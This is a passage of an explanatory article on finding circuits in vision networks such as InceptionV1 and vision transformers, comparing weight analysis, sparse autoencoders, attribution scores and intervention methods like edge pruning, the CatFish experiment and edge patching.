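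The formula leaves out the later layer's ReLU, which acts on each neuron before anything combines them. If the second of the later neurons is below zero for a photograph, it contributes nothing, and the effect of the earlier feature falls from 0.856 to 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.64. The weight between single neurons describes exactly what enters the ReLU, but for directions even that depends on which neurons are active.

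### Multiplying weights across layers

Two neurons may also be several layers apart. If W₁ connects the first layer to the second and W₂ connects the second to the third, the product W₁W₂ sums the contributions of every path from the first layer to the third. Voss and colleagues call the result expanded weights. Even neighbouring named layers in InceptionV1 require expanded weights, because many of the model's branches first reduce the previous layer to a small number of channels and then apply a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 convolution. The curve grids described above are also expanded weights.

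Expanded weights can make a circuit easier to understand. Neuron 208 in mixed3b responds to an absence of colour at the centre of its receptive field. Its five strongest inputs in mixed3a all distinguish black and white from colour, but each has a different arrangement, and their combined effect is not obvious. Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights through to the layer before mixed3a and could then see that the inputs together respond when the centre has no colour.

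The product is exact only if the layers in between are linear, and they contain ReLUs. The error can be total. Let h be the amount by which fine detail on the left of a patch exceeds fine detail on the right, so that h is negative when the right has more. Two detectors respond to the two cases, and a boundary detector adds them up:

D₁ = ReLU(h)  
D₂ = ReLU(−h)  
B = ReLU(D₁ + D₂)

The expanded weight from h to B is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. But B is 2 when h is 2 or −2, and 0 when h is 0, so B depends only on h.

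InceptionV1 contains a close example. Neuron 345 in mixed3b detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture in both directions. Voss and colleagues show that neurons two layers back can strongly influence the detectors that feed it even when their expanded weights to neuron 345 largely cancel. So a product of zero does not rule out influence the way the absence of any path does.

Voss and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as finding the largest gradient that one neuron can have with respect to the other, or calculating the gradient on a particular image. Both recover the influence between the two neurons by accounting for which ReLUs are active, which the weights alone do not determine.

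### Why a large weight may not matter

Even between adjacent layers, a neuron's contribution depends on its activation as well as on the weight. A weight of 0.9 from a neuron that never exceeds 0.1 on real photographs adds at most 0.09, while a weight of 0.2 from a neuron that often reaches 3 adds 0.6.

The size of a weight is also partly arbitrary. The invented car neuron from earlier has a weight of 0.8 on a wheel input of 2. Doubling all the weights and the constant that feed the wheel neuron raises its activation to 4. If its outgoing weights are then halved, the weight to the car neuron becomes 0.4 and the contribution is still 1.6. Because ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged, both networks give the same output for every image. But ranking the car neuron's inputs by weight will put wheels lower in the second network. Such a ranking is reasonable only if the inputs have similar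 ranges of activation, which has to be measured on images.

Many small weights can together have a large effect. A hundred inputs with weights of 0.02 and activations of 1 together contribute 2, more than the wheel neuron does. Voss and colleagues found it impractical to study the long tail of small weights and say they don't know how much of the explanation it contains. Selecting neurons by weight also failed in a later intervention experiment, the CatFish test, which is some evidence that these concerns matter in practice.

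Polysemantic neurons make even a well-measured weight ambiguous, such as the truck neuron's weight from 4e:55. Other weights can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the truck neuron has a weight of 1 from 4e:55 and a weight of −1 from a pure cat neuron. On a photograph of a car, 4e:55 has an activation of 2 and the cat neuron has an activation of 0, so the truck neuron receives 2. On a photograph of a cat, both have an activation of 2, and their weighted contributions cancel. The truck neuron in effect uses only the car meaning of 4e:55, but a researcher can see this only by considering both weights. With hundreds of inputs, many of them polysemantic, nobody can work through the combinations by hand.

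### Replacing neurons with sparse-autoencoder features

The usual response is to give up neurons as the units of the circuit. A sparse autoencoder approximates the list of activations x in a layer as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one learned feature, and each f is how active that feature is on the current input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most of the f values at zero. If the features that come out have one meaning each, the formula n₁Wn₂ᵀ can connect them in place of the neurons, and the 25 possible relations between two neurons with five meanings each become separate numbers.

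In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied autoencoders to the network's first five layers. They found curve features at orientations missing from the well-studied family of curve neurons. A diagram of the connections between neurons would have omitted these features and everything they feed into. One neuron that responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, appeared to split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

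A neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations split less cleanly. Gorton obtained two features for single curves and a leftover feature for the double curve. Suspecting that the leftover was a failure of the autoencoder, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on active features. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened. This fits the suspicion, but it also means that the features found depend on a setting the researcher chooses, and so does any circuit drawn between them. Gorton calls the work a very early report and does not try to show how typical its examples are.

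*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) moves on to the later layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, and to connections. Its autoencoders keep the 32 most active features and set the others to zero. In mixed4b, Bozoukov found features for animals facing left and animals facing right. Both feed an animal-face feature in mixed4c, which feeds several dog features. This resembles the dog-head circuit, which is encouraging because the earlier team found that circuit by studying neurons.

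The evidence for this circuit is weaker than for the curves. Bozoukov describes two ways to link features, the n₁Wn₂ᵀ formula and an ablation procedure, but doesn't specify which one produced the circuit. Bozoukov also describes the middle feature as detecting animal faces in one part of the paper and animals near the bottom of the picture in another. Finally, Bozoukov suspects that the network partly copies features from mixed4b to mixed4c. If so, some strong links between the two layers may not represent any new computation.

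### Do all circuits use the same features?

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has a more basic objection to this repair. A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations as one sum of features, and a circuit diagram uses those features as its nodes. This assumes that every circuit reading from the layer uses the same set of features, but training doesn't force the network to work that way.

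His example is a language model that represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions, which correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal is a combination of these attributes. Some circuits use the elephant direction, perhaps to look up a fact about elephants, and others use the size direction, which also applies to houses. If the autoencoder learns the animals, a circuit that uses size appears to have a thousand small connections, one from each animal. If it learns the attributes, the elephant circuit appears to have fifty connections, one from each attribute. Including both sets of features does not help, because each set already accounts for the whole activation, so the two together would count it twice.

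The same thing could happen with dog breeds and their attributes in a vision model. Two features that both use ear shape would then seem to draw on dozens of breed features, and a researcher might conclude that they share much more than they do.

Some critics reply that if an elephant is nothing more than its attributes, the attributes are the real units and "elephant" is only a name for a common combination. Bushnaq answers that a circuit which reads exactly that combination is a real part of the network, and that a diagram made only of attributes makes the circuit very hard to recognise. This seems right for anyone who wants to know what a later feature depends on. Bushnaq expects that trained networks are commonly built like this, but calls this a guess.

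He proposes that researchers reverse the order of work, first splitting the computation into simple parts and then learning the features from the directions that those parts read and write. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, try to do this by splitting a network's weights into a sum of components, only a few of which are needed for any one input. In the simplest case, a component reads how far the activations point in one direction and writes a proportional amount in another. One component could read "elephant" and another "size" from the same layer, without both having to fit into one list. The method recovered known mechanisms in toy models better than its predecessor, which also needed too much compute to run on larger models.

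Researchers cannot work from the weights alone, because any matrix can be split into a sum of components in many ways, just as 6 is both 4 + 2 and 5 + 1. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) makes this point and argues that the weights do not determine which components the model uses on its data. Its method therefore ties the components to features in the activations. Researchers can interpret and edit the resulting components in language models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion weights.

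Progress on language models has been quick. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy transformer and located components for concepts such as "golf" in GPT-2-small, an early language model. By October 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) had used weight components to build circuit graphs and split attention layers into specialised units. The paper says the methods will probably need further improvement as models grow.

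Nobody appears to have published a comparable decomposition of a vision model's weights. The closest work is *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), which covers convolutional networks and the vision transformer ViT-B. It decomposes hidden neurons' contributions to an output, so its components describe what the network does on given images. In both kinds of network, fewer neurons mattered to the output than were active. In ViT-B, groups of neurons found from contributions were better targets for intervention than groups found from activations.

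## What activations and gradients across layers show

Because activations change from one photograph to the next, a neuron's most important input can change too. Suppose a neuron F has two inputs:

F = ReLU(0.8 × E₁ + 0.3 × E₂ − 0.5)

E₁ has a larger weight than E₂ (0.8 compared with 0.3). On one photograph, E₁ is 0.5 and E₂ is 3, so F is ReLU(0.4 + 0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8. We can score each input by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which is the slope of F with respect to that input. While F is above zero, the slope is the input's weight, so E₁ scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and E₂ scores 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. E₂ ranks first here despite its smaller weight. On a second photograph, E₁ is 2 and E₂ is 0, so E₁ ranks first with a score of 1.6 to E₂'s 0.

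The network is the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on the images as well as the model. Averaging over images does not remove this dependence. Over the two photographs, E₁ averages 1.0 and E₂ averages 0.45. If nine photographs in ten resemble the first one, E₁ averages 0.52 and E₂ averages 0.81, which reverses the ranking.

The score depends on images, but it avoids two problems with weights. First, the arbitrary scale of the weights doesn't affect it, because if a neuron's activation doubles and its outgoing weight halves, the score stays the same. Second, the gradient accounts for which ReLUs are active. The boundary detector B in the previous section depended only on h, yet its expanded weight from h was zero. Activation times gradient gives 2 × 1 = 2 when h is 2, and (−2) × (−1) = 2 when h is −2.

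### Cross-Layer Attribution

Rajaram and colleagues built a method on this idea, Cross-Layer Attribution. Its score for a neuron m and a neuron n in the next layer, on image x, is

score(x, m, n) = |aₘ| × ∂‖aₙ‖ / ∂aₘ

where aₘ is the activation of m and ‖aₙ‖ is the overall size of n's activations across the image (the square root of the sum of their squares). The first factor measures how active the earlier neuron is. The second measures how much a small increase in it would raise the later one.

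The user supplies images that contain some concept and chooses k, the number of neurons to keep in each layer. The program then works as follows:

1. It scores every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers on every image and averages the scores over the images.
2. In the first layer, it picks the k neurons with the highest total score towards the whole next layer.
3. Moving forward, it picks the k neurons in each layer that receive the highest total score from those already picked in the layer before.
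4. It sweeps backward, replacing each layer's choice with the k neurons that contribute most to those picked in the following layer, and then sweeps forward again.
5. It repeats the sweeps until the set stops changing.

A small invented example, with k = 1, shows why the sweeps are useful. A and B are in the first layer, and P, Q and R are in the second:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 5 |
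| B | 7 | 8 | 0 |

The program starts with A, whose total of 16 beats B's 15, and then picks P. On the backward sweep, B replaces A because it contributes more to P. On the forward sweep, Q replaces P. The link from B to Q is the strongest in the table, so nothing changes after that. But if the score from B to P were 5 instead of 7, A would remain the best input to P and the program would stop there, even though the link from B to Q would still score 8. The program can therefore stop before finding the best circuit.

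To test the method on a known circuit, Rajaram and colleagues ran it on three layers of InceptionV1 (mixed4b to mixed4d), selecting five neurons per layer (k = 5). They used 100 ImageNet photographs, 25 each of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. The resulting 15 neurons included all four from the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had read from the weights. Rajaram and colleagues describe the other 11 as selective for car features too.

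The method recovered the four known neurons, which is good evidence that it can find a real circuit without anyone inspecting neurons by hand. The other eleven are weaker evidence because every photograph contained a car and the score rises with activation, so the method was always likely to pick neurons that respond to cars. It also returns five neurons per layer whether three or thirty matter. Rajaram and colleagues call this fixed shape the method's main limitation.

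The result is also some evidence that the road is not among the car neuron's main inputs. Most photographs of cars presumably show some road, so a road detector would have been active and could have scored well. But by Rajaram and colleagues' description, none of the five neurons chosen in mixed4b detects roads. A road detector could still contribute too weakly to reach the top five.

The choice of k seems to matter little. The program builds each circuit from scratch, so the circuits for 50 and 55 neurons per layer could be quite different. Rajaram and colleagues compared circuits of consecutive sizes by intersection over union and never found an overlap below 0.85. The highest possible overlap for sizes 50 and 55 is 50/55, or about 0.91, which occurs when the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

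The two-photograph example gives reason to worry that a circuit could also change with the choice of images. Żukowska and colleagues describe neuron-based circuit discovery as brittle and point to *Certified Circuits* (2026) as a remedy. That method guarantees mathematically that a component will stay in the circuit after a limited number of edits to the image set.

### Granular Concept Circuits

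Cross-Layer Attribution produces one circuit for whatever the chosen images have in common. A single photograph contains many concepts, and Kwon, Lee and Choi designed *Granular Concept Circuits* to produce a separate circuit for each one.

The method starts from neurons whose activations on the photograph are in the top 1% of their activations over the dataset. It then looks for links from these neurons using the two scores described earlier, the effect of setting a neuron to zero (sensitivity) and the overlap in top images (semantic flow). For sensitivity, the program gives a score of zero to any later neuron whose activation rises, and divides each fall by the total of the falls. Falls of 3 and 1 and a rise of 2 therefore become 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

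The program sets the threshold for sensitivity by fitting a statistical model of extreme values to the upper tail of the scores, and keeps only exceptionally high scores. Kwon and colleagues recommend starting the tail at the 90th to 95th percentile, because looser settings added neurons without much benefit. The threshold for semantic flow is the average score over all neurons in the next layer. Each neuron that passes both thresholds becomes a new starting point, and the search continues until no more links qualify. In a photograph of a scoreboard, the program found 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

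To check that the circuits matter, Kwon and colleagues set all their neurons to zero and measured the change in the model's logit, the raw score for a class before the model converts it into a probability. For comparison they removed equally many neurons at random, and equally many from outside the circuits. The average logits over 100 photographs were:

| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons outside circuits removed |
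|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

For transformers, they measured accuracy because the models' normalisation can hide a change in logits. Removing the circuits from a vision transformer lowered its accuracy from 76.6% to 58.5%, whereas its accuracy was 77.2% after removing random neurons. The drops were larger in two other transformers, from 81.9% to 36.9% in Swin and from 62.2% to 23.8% in CLIP.

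The chosen neurons clearly matter to the output, but comparing them with random neurons is a weak test, because many random neurons are probably barely active on the photograph. Comparing them with equally active neurons would have been a stricter test. Removing all the chosen neurons at once also doesn't test the links between them.

A second experiment did test links, in the last block of ResNet-50. Kwon and colleagues removed links in order of score, strongest first, and then added them back in the same order. Performance changed as expected, but it changed slightly faster when Cross-Layer Attribution ranked the links. Kwon and colleagues reply that Cross-Layer Attribution finds a single circuit tied to the class, while their own method separates the concepts. This fairly describes how the methods differ in purpose, but it gives no reason to trust their individual links more.

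### Links between features that look different

The semantic-flow requirement could hide the kind of dependence that the wheel-and-car question is about. Suppose the top 50 images of a wheel neuron are close-ups of bicycle and wagon wheels, and the top 50 images of a car neuron show whole cars. The two sets share no images, so the semantic-flow score is 0. The method will reject the link even if setting the wheel neuron to zero halves the car neuron's activation.

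How often this happens is unclear. Most pairs of neurons share few top images, so the average overlap is probably low, and a wheel-to-car link might exceed it with two or three shared photographs. Kwon and colleagues chose the average because too high a threshold could remove valid connections, especially where neurons are polysemantic. They also show pairs with high sensitivity and low overlap, so the filter does discard some strong links.

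They use a filter because nonlinearity can produce strong links between unrelated neurons, which would be impossible to interpret. Filtering makes sense if the aim is a circuit that a person can label with a single concept. It also offers some protection when a polysemantic neuron affects the next layer through a meaning other than the one under study. But one feature can depend on another even when their top images don't look alike.

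The requirement also favours features that persist from one layer to the next. A neuron for blue in one layer and a copy of it in the next will share nearly all their top images, although the network has computed nothing new. In the published examples, broad blue tones lead to blue scales and then to decorative blue patterns, and round shapes lead to other round things. These may well be real circuits, but they are also what one would expect after filtering for similarity. More than 90% of the 33 people in a user study found the connections appropriate, but this means little because the method had already removed many that would have looked odd.

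### Earlier methods

Scores of this kind predate both methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the model's score for a class and passes it back through the layers, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In the opening example, F's 0.8 would be split between E₁ and E₂ in the ratio of 4 to 9, or about 0.25 and 0.55. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) extends this by letting relevance pass only through chosen hidden neurons, which separates the contributions of different concepts. For one picture of a dog, "fur" was more relevant than "eye". *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies the technique to a convolutional network that processes DNA sequences.

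In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) studied how the response of a single hidden neuron arises, rather than what contributes to the network's final answer. They scored the kernels leading to the neuron (a kernel is the grid of weights between two neurons), deleted those with low scores, and checked whether the neuron's activations over 2,000 images still correlated with the original ones. Across several networks, pruning by gradient-based scores preserved the activations better than pruning by weight size. For one neuron in AlexNet, an early image classifier, a circuit of 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to it closely reproduced its pattern of activity. The neuron responded mainly to a magenta dot. This is an extreme case, since other neurons lost their response quickly under pruning.

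Hamblin and colleagues also used pruning to study a polysemantic neuron that responds to terriers and to metal cylinders. They extracted one circuit that kept the response to terriers but largely lost the response to cylinders, and another that did the reverse. If the neuron were responding to some hidden similarity between terriers and cylinders, each circuit should have preserved both responses. The two circuits used much the same kernels in the first layer and diverged after that. When the researchers instead split the images at random, so that both halves contained terriers and cylinders, the resulting circuits were nearly the same.

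*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) uses activations and gradients to split polysemantic neurons. For each of a neuron's 100 top images, the method multiplies activation by gradient for every neuron in the layer below, which gives a list of contributions. It then clusters images with similar lists and treats each cluster as a separate "virtual" neuron. It split one ResNet-50 neuron into a virtual neuron for lipstick and another for boar. For a neuron like 4e:55, the cat photographs should draw on one set of inputs and the car photographs on another, so a researcher could ask which of the two feeds the truck neuron.

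Clustering by contributions produced groups whose images were more similar to one another, as measured by CLIP, than clustering by activations did. However, the researcher still has to choose the number of clusters, and CLIP similarity is only indirect evidence that the circuits are distinct.

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) study concepts instead of single neurons. They define a concept as a group of image regions that produce similar activations in a layer. To link concepts in two layers, they calculate whether moving the earlier layer's activations towards one concept would bring the later layer's activations closer to the other. In VGG16, a convolutional network, they found a concept for a wheel on the road that draws on one concept for wheels and another for asphalt. A test for shared top images may miss this sort of composition because wheels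 and asphalt look nothing alike.

### Replacement models for vision transformers

Most of these methods were easier to apply to convolutional networks, where many neurons have a recognisable meaning. For language models, researchers had begun building replacement models, which substitute interpretable features for neurons, and tracing the links between those features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, extended the idea to vision transformers in 2025. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of three models and interpreted 6,600 of the features by hand.

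Their score for the link from an earlier feature u to a later feature d is

I(u → d) = (slope of m with respect to d) × (slope of d with respect to u) × (u − u₀)

where m is the target and u₀ is the median activation of u over the dataset. Suppose a wheel feature is at 3 and its median is 0. If its slope towards a vehicle feature is 0.5, and the slope of the car score with respect to the vehicle feature is 2, the link scores 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. A feature that is equally active on every photograph scores 0, which helps to exclude the general processing that nearly everything uses.

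To build a circuit, the program picks the k most important features in the last layer. In each earlier layer, it then picks the features with the strongest links to those already chosen. Earlier replacement models ranked features by their links to everything downstream. Kim and colleagues compared the two methods by faithfulness, defined here as the share of the model's score that the circuit preserves, averaged over circuits of different sizes. For a standard vision transformer, the new selection method raised faithfulness from 64.9% to 74.2%.

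Correcting the gradients raised the score further, to 94.1%. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and the correction removes or rescales some of the paths they take backward through the model. With the same correction, circuits made of ordinary neurons reached only 61.4%, so the autoencoder features also made a large difference. The full method scored 85.1% on DINOv2, a model trained without labels, and 82.3% on CLIP.

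Faithfulness concerns the output, so Kim and colleagues also tested the links between features. They removed the circuit's features in one layer and measured how much the activations of its later features fell. In the standard transformer the average fall was 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for circuits of randomly chosen features. The method finds real dependences, but its advantage over chance is much smaller than one might expect from the 94.1%.

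The target m can be a feature instead of a class. When the target was an upward-bulging curve feature in layer 3, the circuit ran from colour contrasts in layer 0 to a line feature in layer 1 and then a curve feature in layer 2. The curve neurons of InceptionV1 also draw on line detectors, so two very different architectures seem to have learned a similar procedure. In another circuit, a feature for freight cars drew on separate features for containers, wheels and graffiti.

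These circuits leave out how information moves. The gradients pass through attention heads and MLP blocks, but the diagram does not show what either does. It also averages each feature over all image patches, so it cannot capture effects of position, such as the car neuron's stronger response to wheels at the bottom.

### Features that bypass layers

All three main methods trace circuits from one layer to the next, which can be misleading in networks where residual connections carry a feature through unchanged.

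In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) extracted 10,000 features from the layer before the output of a ResNet-50. They called a feature simple if its value could be computed from early layers with a linear formula. Simple features included colours, lines and watermarks, while whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. For the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features, they compared each feature's final value with both the input that each block passes along and the values that the block adds to it.

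From about the third block onward, the part passed along unchanged held nearly all the information about simple features. Complex features built up gradually in both parts. So a chain of links for "green" through ten layers may represent one computation followed by nine copies, while a similar chain for whiskers more likely involves new computation at each layer.

Fel and colleagues measured similarity and did not intervene. Information about a colour could be present in an early layer but computed again in a later block, so that the final feature doesn't depend on the early layer for it. Given the residual connections, it is more likely that the information passes directly from the early layer to the final feature. Removing the feature from the early layer would be a more direct test.

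### What the scores miss

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which can be quite different from the effect of removing an input. Take a feature that rises with E but never exceeds 1:

F = 1 − ReLU(1 − E)

When E is 3, F is 1, and changing E slightly does not affect F. The gradient is 0, so activation times gradient is also 0. But setting E to 0 lowers F from 1 to 0. The score is 0 despite this dependence because the ReLU between E and F is inactive when E is 3.

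Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the slope along the path from a baseline to the actual value. As E goes from 0 to 3, the slope is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest. The average slope is 1/3, so the estimated effect is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. Żukowska and colleagues write that such methods give steadier and more faithful results in deep networks than a single gradient. Integrated gradients also require several gradient calculations, while the simpler score requires one.

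These methods also handle inhibition poorly. If the opening example gains a third input with a weight of −0.6 and an activation of 1, F on the first photograph becomes 0.2, and the new input scores −0.6. Rajaram and colleagues keep the neurons with the highest totals, so an inhibitory neuron ranks below one that has no effect. *Granular Concept Circuits* removes the inhibitor, which makes F rise, and its program scores that rise as zero. Hamblin and colleagues use absolute values, which keep the inhibitor but give it the same score as an equally strong excitatory input. A circuit built by either of the first two methods would probably miss the mutual inhibition between the left-facing and right-facing paths of the dog-head circuit.

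Even signed scores can miss inhibition if the images are all of one kind. A cat neuron that stops a truck neuron from responding to cats is inactive on photographs of trucks, so its score there is zero under any of these methods. Photographs of trucks can show what activates the truck neuron, but to find what inhibits it, a researcher also needs images on which it might have fired but did not.

These errors can occur in an ordinary model. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) showed that someone who controls a model can also deliberately change which circuit a pruning method finds in it.

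## What interventions on neurons and connections show

An intervention measures how much one feature contributes to another, which attribution scores only estimate. The most direct way to test whether the network computes F from E is to run it on an image, change E partway through, run the later layers with that change, and compare F with its original value.

If removing E changes F, that is very strong evidence that F depends on E. The image is the same in both runs and nothing else in E's layer is different, so a correlation with some other feature can't explain the result. If F stays the same, that is much weaker evidence that F doesn't depend on E, because something else may have made up for the loss or the researcher may have tried the wrong image.

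### Removing a neuron and cutting a connection

The invented car neuron had an activation of 1.0 on a photograph where its wheel input was 2. Suppose the same wheel neuron also feeds a bicycle neuron in the car neuron's layer:

bicycle = ReLU(0.7 × 2 − 0.4) = 1.0

A researcher can remove the wheel neuron or cut just one of its connections:

| | Car neuron | Bicycle neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 1.0 | 1.0 |
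| Wheel neuron set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Only the wheel-to-car connection cut | 0 | 1.0 |

Ablating the wheel neuron removes its input to every neuron that uses it. This doesn't matter when an experiment records the car neuron's own activation, but most experiments record the model's final answer. If the score for "car" falls, the reason might be the car neuron, the bicycle neuron or any other neuron that uses the wheel neuron's output. Cutting only the connection from the wheel neuron to the car neuron narrows this down, because the car neuron then computes its value as if the wheel input were zero, while the bicycle neuron still receives 2.

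Researchers can also replace an activation with a value other than zero. In activation patching, they run the model on a second image and substitute the value from that run. Path patching makes the substitution along only one route through the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that path patching, unlike patching a whole component, lets researchers study how components affect one another.

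### How edge pruning works

Rajaram and colleagues cut the connections between the first two layers of a circuit with a procedure that they call edge pruning:

1. Run the image through the intact network and save the activations in both layers.
2. Run it again, but set the circuit's neurons in the first layer to zero.
3. Compute the second layer from this altered first layer.
4. In the second layer, restore every neuron outside the circuit to its saved value.
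5. Continue from the second layer to the output.

Suppose the circuit consists of the wheel neuron in the first layer and the car neuron in the second. Step 3 gives 0 for both the car and bicycle neurons, and step 4 restores the bicycle neuron to 1.0. Only the car neuron then passes a changed value forward, which has the same effect as cutting the connection from the wheel neuron to the car neuron.

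When a circuit has k neurons in each of two layers, edge pruning cuts all k × k connections between them at once. For k = 50 that is 2,500 connections, and the result cannot show which of them mattered. The second-layer neurons also keep their inputs from outside the circuit, so they may stay partly active.

Rajaram and colleagues also use a more aggressive version, circuit pruning, which zeroes the circuit's neurons in every layer and holds all other neurons at their saved values. In a network where no connection bypasses the last of these layers, this has the same effect on the output as zeroing the circuit's neurons in that layer alone. The layer's other neurons are held at their saved values, so changes to earlier layers cannot affect the output. Circuit pruning therefore tests whether the circuit's neurons in the last layer matter, but provides little evidence about the connections leading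 to them.

### The CatFish experiment

An intervention method is hard to judge on a network whose workings nobody knows. Rajaram and colleagues therefore tried to train one in which they knew how the features should combine. They picked ten ImageNet classes with clearly different meanings and paired them to make 20 new classes, such as tabby-pajama and sportscar-loafer. For each image, they shrank one picture from each of the two paired classes to 100 by 100 pixels and placed both, without overlap, on a 300 by 300 background in the average colour of ImageNet. They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on 60,000 of these composites, 3,000 per class, and called the dataset CatFish. The test images came from different source pictures.

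A model can solve this task by detecting the two ingredients and combining them. If it does, the answer "tabby-pajama" depends on a tabby feature and a pajama feature.

Rajaram and colleagues looked for each ingredient's circuit in the last three layers, using 25 composites that showed the same ingredient twice, such as two tabbies. Cross-Layer Attribution chose one set of neurons, and for comparison they chose sets of the same size in three other ways. They then applied edge pruning to each set and measured accuracy separately on the classes with the ingredient and those without it:

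| How they chose the neurons | Accuracy on classes with the ingredient | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer Attribution | Largest fall, by a wide margin | Small rise |
| Highest activation | Clear fall | Small rise |
| Largest weights | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| At random | Almost no change | Almost no change |

The small rise makes sense, because a model that can no longer detect tabbies also stops giving wrong answers that involve tabbies.

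The comparison between the first two rows is the most informative. Both methods favour active neurons, but only Cross-Layer Attribution also considers the gradient, and the two sets of neurons overlapped little. High activation is evidently a poor guide to which neurons the later layers use. The failure of the largest-weights method is less informative, since it seems to pick the same sort of neurons whatever the ingredient. Olah and colleagues had instead followed the strongest inputs of a known car neuron.

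The model's wrong answers are more revealing than its accuracy. After pruning the sports car circuit, Rajaram and colleagues gave the model images of the class sportscar-loafer. It assigned roughly equal probability to every class that contains a loafer, including pajama-loafer and shoppingcart-loafer. The model still recognised the loafer but had lost its evidence about the other ingredient, whereas general damage to the network should have spread the probability over all 20 classes. The loss can also be partial, since the probability of the correct class fell gradually as the researchers pruned larger and larger tabby circuits.

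They ran a related test on the ordinary InceptionV1, without CatFish. Using path patching, they replaced the values along the paths of the car circuit with values from a photograph of a banana, and measured how much the model's output changed on photographs of sports cars. Patching the circuit from Cross-Layer Attribution changed the output more than patching circuits chosen by weights, by attribution to the output, or at random.

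### Composite labels and composite computation

Rajaram and colleagues made the CatFish labels composite, but the model's computation need not be. Training rewards only the right answer, so the network could in principle have learned a single detector for each combination, or a separate sports car detector for each class that includes a sports car.

The loafer result is evidence against single detectors for whole combinations. Sportscar-loafer remained about as likely as the other loafer classes, as one would expect if the model had lost only the sports car half. If the pruned circuit had contained a detector for sportscar-loafer as a unit, breaking it should have made that class less likely than the others.

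The edge pruning result does not rule out several sports car detectors. A circuit with dozens of neurons per layer could contain one for each class, and edge pruning would disable them all at once. Pruning smaller groups of neurons could distinguish a shared detector from separate ones, since removing a shared detector should affect every sports car class and removing a separate one only its own.

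CatFish is also a fairly easy case. InceptionV1 could already recognise all ten ingredient classes, so fine-tuning probably had to do little more than combine existing features near the output. The two ingredients are also separate pictures placed side by side, rather than a part and a whole like a wheel and a car. The experiments measure only the model's final answer, so they show that the output depends on the tabby circuit, but not that one hidden feature depends on another.

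The experiment is good evidence that Cross-Layer Attribution finds neurons the output depends on, but much weaker evidence about how an ordinary network uses wheels to detect cars. A stricter test would use a network with weights set by hand, like those of the artificial curve detectors, because the researchers would then know the true dependences as well as the labels.

### Patching connections in a vision transformer

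Żukowska and colleagues apply patching to individual connections in vision transformers. Their method, Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLP blocks, the model's input and its output scores. An edge runs from one node to a later one if the later node takes as input what the earlier one added to the residual stream.

A full graph of this kind has too many edges to test, so in Vi-CD all the heads in a layer share one input node. Each earlier component then has one edge to that node instead of one to each head. ViT-B, the standard model in the study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its graph has about 2,000 edges with this scheme.

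To cut an edge, the program replaces what it carries with the value from a corrupted image. The input to a node v is

input to v = sum over earlier nodes u of [ i × r(u, clean) + (1 − i) × r(u, corrupted) ]

where r(u, …) is what u adds to the residual stream on each image, and i is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. In a real model each contribution is a long list of numbers, but single numbers are enough to see how it works:

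| Earlier node | Clean image | Corrupted image |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Head B | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| MLP block | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The intact input is 2.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. If the circuit keeps only the edge from head A, the input is 2.0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 2.4, nearly the same. If it keeps only the other two edges, the input drops to 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.0.

When the program has cut several edges, u must compute its "clean" contribution from its own patched input. Otherwise, cutting an edge early in the model could never affect the output.

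For the corrupted image, Żukowska and colleagues want a picture without the object but otherwise as normal as possible. They use a dataset in which a program has outlined the object in each photograph, removed it and filled the gap with plausible background, so a picture of a zebra on grass becomes a picture of grass. This is less likely to push the model into an unusual state than covering the object with a grey rectangle.

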